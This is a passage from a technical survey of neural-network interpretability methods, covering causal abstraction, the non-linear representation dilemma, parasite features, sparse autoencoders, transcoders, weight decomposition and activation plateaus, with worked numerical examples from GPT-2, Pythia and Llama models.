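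$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \quad h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_3 - x_4), \quad h_4 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_4 - x_3).$$

If the first pair matches, $h_1$ and $h_2$ are both zero. If it doesn't, one of them is positive. Let $p = h_1 + h_2$ and $q = h_3 + h_4$, which are the sizes of the differences within the two pairs. The second hidden layer has the units

$$g_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(p - q), \quad g_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(q - p), \quad g_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(p), \quad g_4 = \mathrm{ReLU}(q),$$

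and the output is

$$o = \mathrm{ReLU}(g_1 + g_2 - 0.99\,g_3 - 0.99\,g_4) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(|p - q| - 0.99\,(p + q)\big).$$

An output of zero means the two pairs show the same relation, and a positive output means they don't. The 2025 paper prints the last two weights as 0.99, which must be a misprint for −0.99. With positive weights, two mismatched pairs would give 1.98, which is the wrong answer. The 2023 paper's formula for a larger version of the network has the minus signs.

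The proposed match pairs $S_1$ with the group $\{h_1, h_2\}$ and sets $S_1$ to 1 when $h_1$ and $h_2$ are equal. It likewise pairs $S_2$ with $\{h_3, h_4\}$, and it sets $R$ to 1 when $o$ is zero. The second hidden layer is not in any group. The table traces the two earlier inputs, and then the interchange intervention that puts the source's $h_3$ and $h_4$ into the base run.

| Run | $h_1$ to $h_4$ | $g_1$ to $g_4$ | Sum before the last ReLU | Output | Circuit's $R$ |
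|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (1, 0, 0, 1) | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | −1.98 | 0 (same) | 1 |
| Source (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 (same) | 1 |
| Base with $h_3$, $h_4$ from source | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 (different) | 0 |

The network matches the circuit in all three runs. We can check the other runs together, because $p$ and $q$ can each be only 0 or 1 and the output depends on nothing else. If exactly one of them is 1, the output is 0.01, and otherwise it is 0. The circuit is therefore a constructive abstraction of the network.

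The larger version has three possible shapes in each position, so it has 81 inputs. Taking $S_1$ and $S_2$ from separate sources gives $81^3$, or about 531,000, combinations of a base and two sources. Geiger and colleagues check that version with code.

### Adding one thousandth to a hidden unit

When both pairs match, every hidden unit is zero. Adding 0.001 to $h_1$ makes it differ from $h_2$, so $S_1$ flips from 1 to 0. The output becomes $0.001 - 0.00099 = 0.00001$, which is positive, so the network's answer flips from "same" to "different". The circuit also gives "different" when $S_1$ is 0 and $S_2$ is 1. The explanation is correct here even though a small perturbation flips both $S_1$ and the network's answer.

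Strictly speaking, though, the abstraction does not cover this change. When the inputs are 0 or 1, $(h_1, h_2)$ can only be (0, 0), (1, 0) or (0, 1). The 2023 paper leaves the maps undefined for hidden values that no input produces, and the 2025 paper also limits constructive abstraction to interventions constrained by what happens on real inputs.

The claim of exactness would be false without this limit. Suppose the first pair matches and the second does not, so the hidden units are (0, 0, 1, 0), and we again add 0.001 to $h_1$. Under the rule for $S_1$, both pairs now count as mismatched, so the circuit gives "same". But the network's output is $0.999 - 0.99 \times 1.001$, or about 0.008, which means "different". When both pairs mismatch, the network gives the right answer only if the larger difference is at most 199 times the smaller one.

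The rule can also fail in the opposite way. When both pairs match, adding 0.001 to both $h_1$ and $h_2$ keeps them equal, so $S_1$ stays at 1, but the output becomes 0.00002 and the answer flips. No input could produce this state, since every input leaves at least one of $h_1$ and $h_2$ at zero.

We can bring the original change inside the domain by using inputs of 0 and 0.001 instead of 0 and 1. Dividing every input by 1,000 divides every later number by 1,000 and changes no signs, so the circuit is still an exact abstraction. The hidden units now take the value (0.001, 0) on an actual input, so changing (0, 0) to (0.001, 0) is an interchange intervention. It flips $S_1$ and the output, as the circuit predicts.

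Exact abstraction guarantees correct predictions only for a stated set of interventions, so it doesn't make a feature reading stable. The set can include a tiny change and exclude a large one. Most random changes to an activation fall outside it, as do most other interventions that create states the network never reaches by itself.

### Why trained networks need a change of basis

In the hand-built network, each variable has its own neurons. Training rarely produces anything so tidy. The 2023 paper has a small example in which two neurons store two bits, $b_1$ and $b_2$, rotated by 20 degrees:

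$$n_1 = 0.94\,b_1 + 0.34\,b_2, \qquad n_2 = -0.34\,b_1 + 0.94\,b_2.$$

The output is 1 if both bits are 1. The later layer computes this by undoing the rotation and checking that the bits add up to 2.

Suppose the base has bits (0, 1) and we want to set its first bit to 1, using a source with bits (1, 1). The simple model predicts that the output will change to 1. If we copy $n_1$ from the source, the neurons become (1.28, 0.94). Undoing the rotation gives values of about 0.88 and 1.32 for the bits, which add up to 2.20, so the output stays at 0. If we instead undo the rotation, copy the first bit and rotate back, the output is 1. The network stores and uses the first bit as a direction that involves both neurons, so an account in terms of features can be true of a network even when the same account in terms of neurons is false.

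Geiger and colleagues call a one-to-one redescription of a network's state, such as a rotation, a translation. A simple model is an abstraction under translation of a network if it is a constructive abstraction of the network after some translation from an allowed class $\mathcal{C}$. On their view, this is what it means for the network to implement the simple model. They report that researchers found no direct match between the circuit and groups of neurons in a network trained on the two-pairs task, but that rotating a hidden layer was enough to find one.

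Researchers often find the rotation with a method called distributed alignment search. In the version that *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) describes, it learns a matrix $R$ whose $k$ columns are perpendicular directions of length 1. The aim is that swapping the part of an activation that lies along those directions should change the output as the algorithm predicts. With a base activation $h_b$ and a source activation $h_s$, the patched activation is

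$$h' = h_b + R R^\top (h_s - h_b).$$

The network's weights stay fixed while the search adjusts $R$. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

An algorithm that scores below 100% may still be a good explanation. Suppose a trained network treats one mismatched pair of inputs as a match. An algorithm that includes this exception would score higher than the plain circuit, but Geiger and colleagues suggest that the plain circuit may still explain more. The plain circuit also lets us say that the network misrepresents those two inputs as the same, whereas under the algorithm with the exception, the mistake would count as correct behaviour.

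### Any algorithm on any network

Some translations are much stranger than a rotation. Geiger and colleagues describe a second circuit for the two-pairs task. Its variable $D_1$ records whether the first pair matches, while $D_2$ computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. The result copies $D_2$, so changing $D_1$ has no effect on it.

But we can define $S_1$ as $D_1$ and let $S_2$ be 1 whenever $D_1$ and $D_2$ are equal. Under this translation, the second circuit implements the first. To set $S_1$ to 0, we have to hold $D_1$ at 0 and replace the mechanism of $D_2$ with one that reports whether the second pair mismatches. Many people would say this rebuilds the circuit rather than finding a variable in it.

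Philosophers know a more general form of this worry from Hilary Putnam and John Searle. They argued that if we may map physical states onto computational states however we like, almost any object implements almost any computation. A common reply was to require the causal structure to match as well. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this isn't enough. If any translation is allowed, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that meets five assumptions:

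- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

These are fairly mild. The second, for example, almost surely holds for a transformer with random weights, if we ignore rounding.

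The proof works because each activation identifies the input that produced it. A translation can therefore act as an enormous lookup table. It finds the input, computes the values of the algorithm's variables, and writes each value into a separate coordinate. When someone changes one of these coordinates, the reverse translation picks an activation that leads to the output the algorithm requires. The third assumption guarantees that such an activation exists. The translation therefore computes the algorithm, and the network only has to keep its inputs distinguishable and its outputs reachable.

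A lookup table that exists in principle might be impossible to learn, so Sutter and colleagues also ran experiments. They first trained a small network on the two-pairs task, representing each object as a list of four numbers. When they allowed only rotations, the match with the circuit became much worse in the third layer, which seemed to show where the network kept its variables. When they used a flexible non-linear translation (a reversible neural network), the match was nearly perfect in every layer. Even on networks with random weights, the most flexible translation reached over 80% accuracy.

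The next experiment used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences like one that introduces Juana and Kristi and ends "Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has a single intermediate variable, which records the order in which the names appear. Only the two largest models learned the task. But with a flexible translation, the algorithm matched models of every size, and it matched models with random weights perfectly.

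Those random models do not solve the task, so they break the fifth assumption, and the problem evidently occurs even where the theorem does not apply. An untrained model cannot have learned to track the order of names, so its perfect score must come mostly from the translation.

The search failed for a third algorithm for the two-pairs task, which begins by copying the first object and stayed near 50% under every translation. Sutter and colleagues think their translation network was too small for it. Geiger and colleagues cite the difficulty of finding such translations as a sign of how contrived they are. The difficulty is real in this case, but not in the language models, where the search worked too well.

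### Restricting the translations

The obvious reply is to allow only simple translations, such as rotations. In the Pythia experiment, the score under a rotation tracked the 410-million-parameter model's performance during training and was nearly perfect only at the end, while flexible translations scored well from the start. As training continued, simpler and simpler translations became sufficient, which suggests that the model came to represent the variable more accessibly.

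But restricting the translations means assuming something about how networks store information, which is partly what researchers want to find out. If a network stores a variable non-linearly, a search over rotations will miss it. For example, small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences store a symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and the symbol's position in the sequence in the vector's size. Geiger and colleagues knew of no such case in a pretrained large language model. Language models do arrange the days of the week in a circle, but a rotation can isolate the plane that contains it.

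Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because linear translations may be too weak, while unrestricted ones make the test trivial. There is no principled way to decide how much added complexity a gain in accuracy justifies. They advise choosing case by case, and using linear translations when there is reason to think the features are linear.

Linear translations can mislead too. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) begins with an absurd hypothesis, that a language model uses the gender of a sentence's subject to choose between "is" and "are". Suppose the activation has two coordinates. The first is −2 for "the man" and 2 for "the woman", and nothing later in the model uses it. The second determines the verb, where a negative value gives "is" and a positive value gives "are". Both subjects are singular, so the second coordinate is −1 for both, and the activations are (−2,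 −1) and (2, −1).

If "the man" is the base and "the woman" is the source, we can swap only the part of the activation that lies along the diagonal between the two axes. The activations differ by (4, 0), and the part of this difference along the diagonal is (2, 2). The patched activation is (0, 1), so the model continues with "are". The swap has used a difference in gender to move the activation along the direction that controls the verb, although gender normally has no effect on the verb. Sutter and colleagues call a combination like this a parasite feature.

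They found this one in a real model, Pythia-1b, using a rotation followed by a linear map on two coordinates. It is obviously false, because the unmodified model outputs "is" after both subjects. Their other main case is more worrying, because a published benchmark had proposed it as plausible. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, and the hypothesis was that it has a variable for carrying the one. If so, putting the "no carry" value from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations could not find such a variable, but the slightly more flexible linear maps could.

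The researchers moved activations within the two dimensions they had found. One direction separated problems with a carry from those without, and moving along the perpendicular direction added ten to the answer or subtracted ten. Removing both dimensions lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model hardly needs them for addition, although other components might have compensated. The researchers could also link the carry direction to changes in the answer by amounts other than ten, but no sensible algorithm for addition would connect a carry to such changes.

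The comparison case was ordinary agreement between singular or plural subjects and their verbs. There, the unmodified activations already lay in the region that produces the right verb, and the direction that separated singular from plural subjects could line up with the one that controlled the verb. So it helps to check where activations lie before any intervention, as well as whether the intervention works.

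Not everyone agrees that such swaps are illusory. In an earlier debate over a related effect, Wu and colleagues argued that an intervention that uses directions later layers ignore isn't automatically wrong, because a real feature may partly overlap with those directions. This defense is harder to apply to the *Parasite Features* cases, because they join two directions that have separate roles.

### Predicting new cases

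Geiger and colleagues instead respond to the triviality problem by accepting that, with unrestricted translations, a network implements a huge number of algorithms. They are content with this minimal definition of implementation, but they deny that every algorithm a network implements explains its behaviour. They think that if we only wanted to explain a fixed list of inputs and outputs, we could hardly ask for more than an abstraction under translation. Usually, though, we also want to know what the network will do with inputs we haven't tried, or after more training.

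Suppose a child solves the two-pairs task with shapes and faces, and we explain this with the circuit containing $S_1$ and $S_2$. If the child can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow, the explanation predicts success with shapes and arrows, whereas a lookup table built from shapes and faces makes no prediction about arrows. If the child fails, then $S_2$ represented, at best, sameness within a narrower domain.

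Some evidence suggests that this standard separates good translations from bad ones. Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible translation on sentences with one set of names, and its accuracy was low on sentences with different names. Geiger and colleagues cite work by Huang and others in which variables found with linear translations helped predict a model's behaviour on altered versions of a task. In one such task, the model judges whether a price lies between two numbers, and the altered version uses a different currency.

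But the new cases have to differ from the old ones in a relevant way. The flexible translations did well on new sentences as long as the names were familiar, and the parasite features also passed tests on held-out examples. So high accuracy on a random test set is weak evidence that the network itself uses the algorithm.

Joshi and colleagues argue that even with better tests, experiments can at best identify an equivalence class, a set of explanations that the available evidence cannot distinguish. They compare this to two iron filings, only one of them magnetised, which look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. Similarly, the two circuits for the two-pairs task agree on all sixteen inputs, and both have a variable that records whether the first pair matches. Holding this variable at the opposite value reverses the answer in one circuit and does nothing in the other.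 If we may also rewrite the mechanism of $D_2$, we can no longer tell the circuits apart, so anyone who claims that a network implements an algorithm has to state which interventions are allowed.

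## Features of the activations and features of the model

Causal abstraction tests a variable that someone has already proposed. For language models, researchers often get candidate variables from sparse autoencoders. An ordinary sparse autoencoder is trained only on the activations at one layer, regardless of how later layers use them, so some of its latents might describe patterns that play no part in the network's computation. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians to join the field, still treats it as an open question whether sparse autoencoders find features that the network uses or only a convenient set of coordinates.

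Some researchers distinguish features of the activations from features of the model. Features of the activations describe the statistics of a layer, for example by letting someone record its activations in as few bits as possible. Features of the model are the variables the network computes with. More precisely, they are the features that give the simplest graph of the whole network, where each node is a feature and each arrow runs from one feature to another that it helps compute.

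### Four ways the two can differ

Suppose a network takes in two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and computes $x + y$. In all the data, the points $(x, y)$ lie on a spiral, but the network treats the two numbers separately and would add any other pair just as well. A plot of the activations will show the spiral, and an autoencoder may learn latents for pieces of it, although the spiral is a property of the data that the network doesn't use. Real text contains far more regularities than a network of limited size can exploit, and many of them probably leave traces in its activations. Fully understanding the activations could therefore be harder than understanding the network.

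In the second example, the activations lie along a curve in ten dimensions. An autoencoder with 500 latents can cut the curve into 500 short pieces, with only a few latents active at a time. The network might instead use 100 directions, which divide most of the curve more coarsely but one stretch very finely, because a later layer depends on that stretch. Few of the 500 latents would then match any of the 100 directions. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, stores token positions along a similar curve, and an autoencoder trained on the input to its first layer cuts that curve into pieces. Making the autoencoder larger doesn't make its latents match the network's directions any better. According to *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026), widening an autoencoder refines its categories until every ray of data, meaning all the activations that point the same way, has its own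 concept.

The third example is a layer that represents red and blue squares and circles. Later layers use colour and shape separately. An autoencoder could describe an object with two latents, "red" and "square", or with one, "red square". The sparsity penalty favours the single latent, so the autoencoder learns four latents, one for each combination, and none for colour or shape alone. Adjusting the penalty probably won't fix this, because one active latent is always sparser than two.

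Sparsity can also have the opposite effect. If every input had three active features from one family and three from another, describing it would take nine latents with pairs but only six with separate features. The autoencoder would then tend to learn the separate features, even if the network computed with the pairs.

The last example is a layer of ten neurons that approximates $x^2$. One way to do this for $x$ between 0 and 10 is

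$$n_k = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - k) \;\text{ for } k = 0, \dots, 9, \qquad \text{output} = n_0 + 2\,(n_1 + \dots + n_9).$$

The output equals $x^2$ at whole numbers and is at most 0.25 too high in between. When $x = 3$, the first three neurons are 3, 2 and 1, the rest are zero, and the output is $3 + 4 + 2 = 9$. If we change the first two neurons to 5 and 1, the output is still 9. The output depends only on the direction with entry 1 for the first neuron and 2 for the second through tenth, and this direction can't be identified from the activations alone.

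Here we can read that direction off the output weights. This would be much harder in a layer where 40,000 neurons compute 80,000 such functions, with ten neurons per function, because each neuron would take part in about twenty functions. An autoencoder would probably find many directions related to each function, and these might even look interpretable, but few would be the direction that a later layer reads.

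### Whether a wrong breakdown matters

Changing a latent and checking whether the output responds only partly separates the two kinds of feature. This test catches latents that have no effect, but any direction that overlaps with one the network uses will have some effect. In the first example, a step along the spiral changes $x$ and $y$, so it usually changes the sum as well, even though the network has no variable for position on the spiral. An intervention is more informative if the researcher predicts the size of the effect in advance, as in the earlier comparison of three networks that read A and B.

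Another objection is that a different breakdown may still be useful. A researcher who finds the latents "red square" and "red circle" has learned that the network represents red things. If a later layer uses only colour, the two latents will affect it in the same way, and the researcher can notice this and merge them.

Defenders of the distinction reply that this argument would also justify using raw neurons. Neurons represent the activations with no reconstruction error, and every linear feature is some combination of them. A researcher could in principle recover the features by studying how later layers combine the neurons, but a decomposition was supposed to make that unnecessary.

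The reply is fair in principle, but latents can be much closer than neurons to a usable account. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Marks and others on how Pythia-70M makes verbs agree with their subjects. About 100 latents accounted for most of the model's performance on the task, whereas about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half. However, the circuits of latents also included the autoencoders' reconstruction errors, and removing the errors in the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

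A composed latent may be good enough for someone who only wants to detect when a concept appears, but it is less useful for predicting what happens after a change. Suppose the network that uses colour is given a red triangle for the first time. If we explain the network in terms of colour, we can predict that later layers will treat the triangle like other red things, but a list of four composed latents gives us no basis for a prediction.

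### The strong feature hypothesis

The distinction assumes that a network has a definite set of features to find. The strong feature hypothesis goes further by assuming that the network represents everything it uses in its computation as a direction (the strong linear representation hypothesis), and that each direction has one meaning that people can understand in isolation. If this were true, a long enough list of features would describe the model completely, and a safety researcher could search the list for dangerous features.

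Critics argue that the idea of a simple concept is unclear, since "dog" could be one concept or a collection of breeds. They add that a direction might have a clear function without representing any property of the input. For instance, a network could count how many times it has repeated some internal step, and a researcher who looked only at the texts that activate this counter would struggle to work out what it does.

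The meaning of a direction may also depend on the circuit that uses it. In small Pythia models, some latents carried information about whether a noun was singular or plural in sentences with relative clauses. The same latents seemed to have narrower meanings when judged by the texts that activated them most.

The most basic criticism is that a system can know something without any part of it representing that knowledge. Suppose a chess program searches many moves ahead and chooses move A over move B because A led to better positions. The program must record its choice somewhere, but it doesn't need a variable for the reason. Nor can every step rely on an explicit representation. If a network used an internal picture of the board to choose a move, some mechanism would still have to get from the picture to the move, and it can't always do so by consulting another picture. It would be surprising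 to find a literal search like the chess program's in a language model's weights, but the argument doesn't depend on finding one.

Even if the strong hypothesis is false, networks can have many features, and finding them can be useful. Whether the hypothesis is true matters most when a search finds nothing. If it is false, finding a feature for deception would still be informative, but failing to find one would be weak evidence that the model cannot deceive.

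The strong hypothesis is hard to test as a whole, because a direction that nobody understands could be noise or an unfamiliar concept. A clear counterexample would be a structure that does a definite job but isn't a single direction. Language models arrange the days of the week on a circle, which comes close. If the days are evenly spaced, "three days later" is a turn of about 154 degrees from any starting day. A single direction with a strength cannot express a position on the circle, so the two coordinates have to be read together. An autoencoder could give each day its own latent, but seven separate latents would hide this regularity. The hypothesis could accommodate the circle by allowing features with several dimensions, but that would make it vaguer and harder to refute.

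### Circuits that read the same layer differently

Even if every feature is a direction with a strength, the activation need not be the sum of all the features. Suppose a layer stores two attributes of animals, size and furriness, as its two coordinates, and represents a bear as $(0.8, 0.6)$. One circuit reads the first coordinate to get the animal's size. Another reads along the bear's direction to look up facts about bears. Both "size" and "bear" are then features of the model. We can write the activation as 0.8 of size plus 0.6 of furriness, or as 1 of bear, but adding both descriptions gives $(1.6, 1.2)$, twice the activation.

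In a larger version, the layer has fifty attributes and a thousand animals. A circuit that reads size appears to have a thousand small connections if we describe the layer by animals, and a circuit that stores a fact about elephants appears to have about fifty connections if we describe it by attributes. Any single list of latents therefore makes some circuits look simple and others complicated. An autoencoder could list all 1,050 directions, but the strengths it assigned them could not all equal the values the circuits read.

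Some people object that the elephant is then only a bundle of attributes. The layer would represent a small, pink, furry elephant with no trunk the same way as a rabbit with the same attributes, so it seems to have no real concept of an elephant. Defenders of the example accept this limitation, but a circuit still reads that particular combination, and a graph of attributes alone would hide this. The same objection could also reduce every feature to a bundle of neurons. It isn't known how common such arrangements are in real networks. If they are common, it would make more sense to look for the circuits first and then see which directions they read and write.

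### Six strengths of claim

"The network represents red squares" could mean several things, and evidence for one meaning may not support another. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of strength for claims about a feature. The last column of the table applies them to the composed latent "red square" in the network that reads colour and shape separately.

| Claim | What has to hold | The "red square" latent |
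|---|---|---|
| Representation | The activation helps to predict the feature | Holds |
| Accessibility | A stated kind of decoder recovers the feature's value within a set error | Holds for a read-out with a threshold |
| Identification | The feature's direction has been found, up to sign and scale | Fails, since the activations are built from colour and shape |
| Functional substitution | The network behaves the same when a reconstruction replaces the activation | Holds for the four familiar objects |
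| Causal deployment | Changing the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway | Behaviour changes, but no later layer reads "red square" |
| Mechanistic faithfulness | The account predicts effects of changes it was not fitted to | Fails for a red triangle |

The claims can't be ranked so that each one guarantees those below it. Shi and colleagues review an experiment on artificial data in which 100-dimensional activations were sums of directions from a known set of 3,200. Two common autoencoder designs explained about 67% of the variance, but only three of the true directions had a close match among the latents. Another design recovered 99.9% of the true directions on similar data, so this failure isn't inevitable. But a researcher who didn't know the true directions could not have detected it from the reconstruction alone.

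Similarly, detecting a feature doesn't show that the network relies on it. Researchers found that language models of different sizes have single neurons that detect French text. Removing such a neuron raised the loss by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in a model with 6.9 billion.

### Learning from more than one layer

If an autoencoder goes wrong because it ignores the rest of the network, one remedy is to include more of the network in its training. To train an end-to-end sparse autoencoder, researchers replace the activation with its reconstruction, run the remaining layers, and adjust the autoencoder to keep the network's predictions the same. They measure the change in predictions by the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Some versions also require the later activations to match the original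 ones.

Shi and colleagues report that an ordinary autoencoder used 593 latents for a cluster around one direction in which the activations varied a lot, while an end-to-end version that also matched later activations used two. Replacing the value along that direction with values from other inputs, at tokens after the first, barely changed the output, so most of the 593 latents seem to have described variation that the network hardly used. But training on the output alone can change how the network reaches its answer, and it produced different latents when the researchers repeated the training.

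A transcoder replaces a computation instead of a single activation. It takes the input of an MLP and learns to predict the MLP's output with a few active latents. This makes connections between layers easier to trace. If latent $i$ has strength $f_i$ and writes along $d_i$, and a later latent $j$ reads along $e_j$, the direct contribution of $i$ to $j$ through the residual stream is

$$f_i \,(d_i \cdot e_j).$$

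Only $f_i$ depends on the input, so we can compute the other factor once from the transcoders' weights. With ordinary autoencoders, the path would run through the MLP's nonlinear function, so both factors would depend on the input.

In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), transcoders did at least as well as sparse autoencoders on sparsity, faithfulness and human interpretability in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. In a later comparison on six layers of Google's Gemma 2 2B, transcoders balanced sparsity against accuracy less well than sparse autoencoders did. The difference may come from how carefully each team tuned its methods.

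In an informal note, Olah (2025) raises the more serious worry that a transcoder can produce the right output using a different algorithm from the network's.

Crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders spread each latent over several layers. A crosscoder's latents read from and reconstruct the activations of several layers at once, so one latent can represent a feature that persists across those layers. On an 18-layer model, a crosscoder reached a lower loss than separate autoencoders with the same total number of latents, but with large training budgets it needed about twice as much computation as they did to reach the same loss. A cross-layer transcoder reads the residual stream at one layer and predicts the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

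This freedom makes it easier to skip steps. Suppose a network computes B from A and then C from B. A cross-layer transcoder can have one latent that detects A and writes C directly. The transcoder will match the network on ordinary inputs, but if someone changes B inside the network, C will change and the explanation won't predict it. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this error in a toy model with known circuits. The transcoders rewrote circuits with several steps as sums of one-step circuits.

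These methods don't fully solve the first of the four problems either. If an MLP only rotated the plane containing the spiral, the spiral would be there before and after, but a transcoder or crosscoder would probably still cut it into pieces.

### Decomposing the weights

Parameter decomposition starts from the weights, which specify everything the network does to its activations. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) introduce a version called VPD and apply it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, or subcomponents:

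$$W \approx \sum_c u_c\, v_c^\top .$$

Each subcomponent reads the activation along $v_c$ and writes the result along $u_c$. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so the method can handle superposition. Since each subcomponent has its own directions, different circuits can read the same layer in different bases.

A second network estimates how important each subcomponent is at each token, as a number $g_c$ between 0 and 1. Training keeps these numbers low while requiring the model's output to stay nearly the same when each subcomponent is multiplied by any number from $g_c$ to 1. An unimportant subcomponent can therefore be turned off, partly or completely, while the output barely changes. There are too many combinations of multipliers to try them all, so training uses some chosen at random and others chosen adversarially to change the output as much as possible.

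Without this requirement, the method could produce one subcomponent for each training example, fitted to give the right output there, and label all the others unimportant. The result would be a lookup table unrelated to the network's workings. With the requirement, the unimportant subcomponents may also be switched back on, and they will distort the output unless they have nothing to do with the example. The requirement also discourages splitting one mechanism into many narrow copies, as in the example of the curve.

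The results fit this reasoning. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times that of their main run, the method still used between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas the number of latents that transcoders used grew roughly in line with the number available. The subcomponents also spanned multiple attention heads. One pair made several heads in a layer attend to recent tokens, and deleting one of the two sharply reduced that attention.

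On average, about 205 subcomponents mattered at each token, but they still explain the model only roughly. Keeping only the subcomponents marked as important raised the model's loss from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, a level the original model had reached after about a tenth of its training. An adversary choosing which supposedly unimportant subcomponents to delete could raise the KL divergence between the resulting and original outputs to 0.83 after 20 steps of improving its choice, and to 40 after 320 steps. Some combinations of these subcomponents therefore matter a great deal. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness is desirable, since an adversary can exploit tiny amounts of interference that would never matter otherwise, but they have no rule for how much robustness is enough.

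A variant that takes less compute provides a better test of whether the pieces are real. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, decompose only the mechanisms that act on chosen inputs and leave the rest of each matrix in one large remainder. They applied this to a 12-layer model that completes two common lines of Python code, "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd". From the 248 subcomponents they found, they picked two pairs that seemed specific to one line or the other. They then swapped the write directions within each pair, rescaling them to match, and left the read directions unchanged.

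The edited model completed "numpy" with "pd" and "pandas" with "np", and its predictions on most other text hardly changed. The decomposition's training had not included this kind of rewiring, so the result is evidence for the most demanding of the six claims. The evidence covers only two memorised completions, though, and redundant mechanisms could still be hidden in the remainder.

For much larger models, the evidence so far is less favourable to VPD. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) decomposed one weight matrix in each of three models, the largest of which, Qwen-3-8B, has about eight billion parameters. They gave a language model five texts, four that activated one component and one that activated a different component, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. For VPD's components, the language model was right 37%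 of the time on GPT-2 small, but only 20% and 22% of the time on the two larger models. For components from their own method, it was right between 57% and 68% of the time.

Cao and colleagues' method ties each piece of the weights to a feature learned from activations, and the two switch on and off together. It trains the pieces to reproduce the output of the matrix itself, which gives a more direct signal than the final output of a deep model. They show that a transcoder is a special case of this scheme. But they left out VPD's main protection against invented pieces, the requirement that unimportant pieces can be removed in any combination, because it gave mixed or worse results in their tests. They also measured the precision of an edit by its effects on the latents of a separate sparse autoencoder. A method that learns from activations may have an advantage on that test, whether or not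 its features are the ones the network uses.

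## How far an activation can be moved before the output changes

The argument for explaining outputs by features rests on the assumption that a network's exact activations could have been different without changing the output. Researchers can test this by moving an activation a little at a time and running the rest of the network after each step. In language models, the output often changes very little at first, in a region called an activation plateau, and then changes a lot over a short distance.

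### Rotating an activation in GPT-2

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, ran the basic experiment on GPT-2 small, which has twelve layers and 768 numbers in each activation:

1. Run the model on ten tokens of web text, and record the residual stream at the last token after the first layer.
2. Pick a direction, and move the activation a short way along it.
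3. Put the moved activation back and run the remaining layers.
4. Measure how much the output probabilities or the late activations have changed, then repeat with a longer move.

A straight move also changes the activation's length. To avoid this, they also rotated activations by an angle $\theta$ towards a unit vector $u$ perpendicular to the activation:

$$h(\theta) = \cos\theta\; h + \sin\theta\;\|h\|\,u .$$

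The KL divergence between the old and new predictions barely changed until the activation had been rotated by about 40 degrees, which moved it by 68% of its own length. When the starting point was instead a random vector with the same mean and covariance as real activations, the predictions began to change immediately, so these plateaus surround real activations and not just any point.

Part of the flatness comes from the KL divergence itself. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, saw a flat start and a sudden rise even when they moved the activation at the end of the network, where no later layer could correct it. For example, suppose there are only two tokens, and the first token's score falls steadily from 5 points ahead of the second's to 5 points behind. When the score is 30% of the way through this fall, the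 KL divergence has reached only 2% of its final value.

Giglemiani and colleagues therefore measured the distance between the original and perturbed activations after the last layer. With this measure, the curve started as a gentle slope instead of a flat line, and still rose sharply later. Activations at the perturbed layer had a typical length of about 56. On average, the curve rose most steeply after a move of 20.6 towards another real activation, or 26.2 towards a random point.

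### Stable regions and linear regions

A path between two real activations often crosses from one plateau to another. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, studied such paths in OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words with "in" at the end. The most likely next tokens were "quiet" and "a". Let $A$ and $B$ be the activations at the last token after the first layer, and let $F(X)$ be the final activation when $X$ replaces $A$. They measured

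$$d(\alpha) = \|F(A) - F(A + \alpha(B - A))\|, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1 .$$

For this pair, the distance stayed nearly level, jumped, and levelled off again. For a pair that differed only in whether a cloud of "mist" or "dust" came out of a book, the distance grew almost in a straight line. Janiak and colleagues conclude that the first pair lies in two different stable regions and the second pair in the same one. But they divided each curve by its final value, so a straight line doesn't show that the total change was small.

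They repeated the measurement on 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages from books. The jumps were sharper in larger models and later in training. Models with random weights gave almost straight lines, so the architecture alone doesn't create the regions. They saw similar results in several other model families but not in Gemma. However, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) used a different measurement in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* and found plateaus in Gemma 2 9B and five other models.

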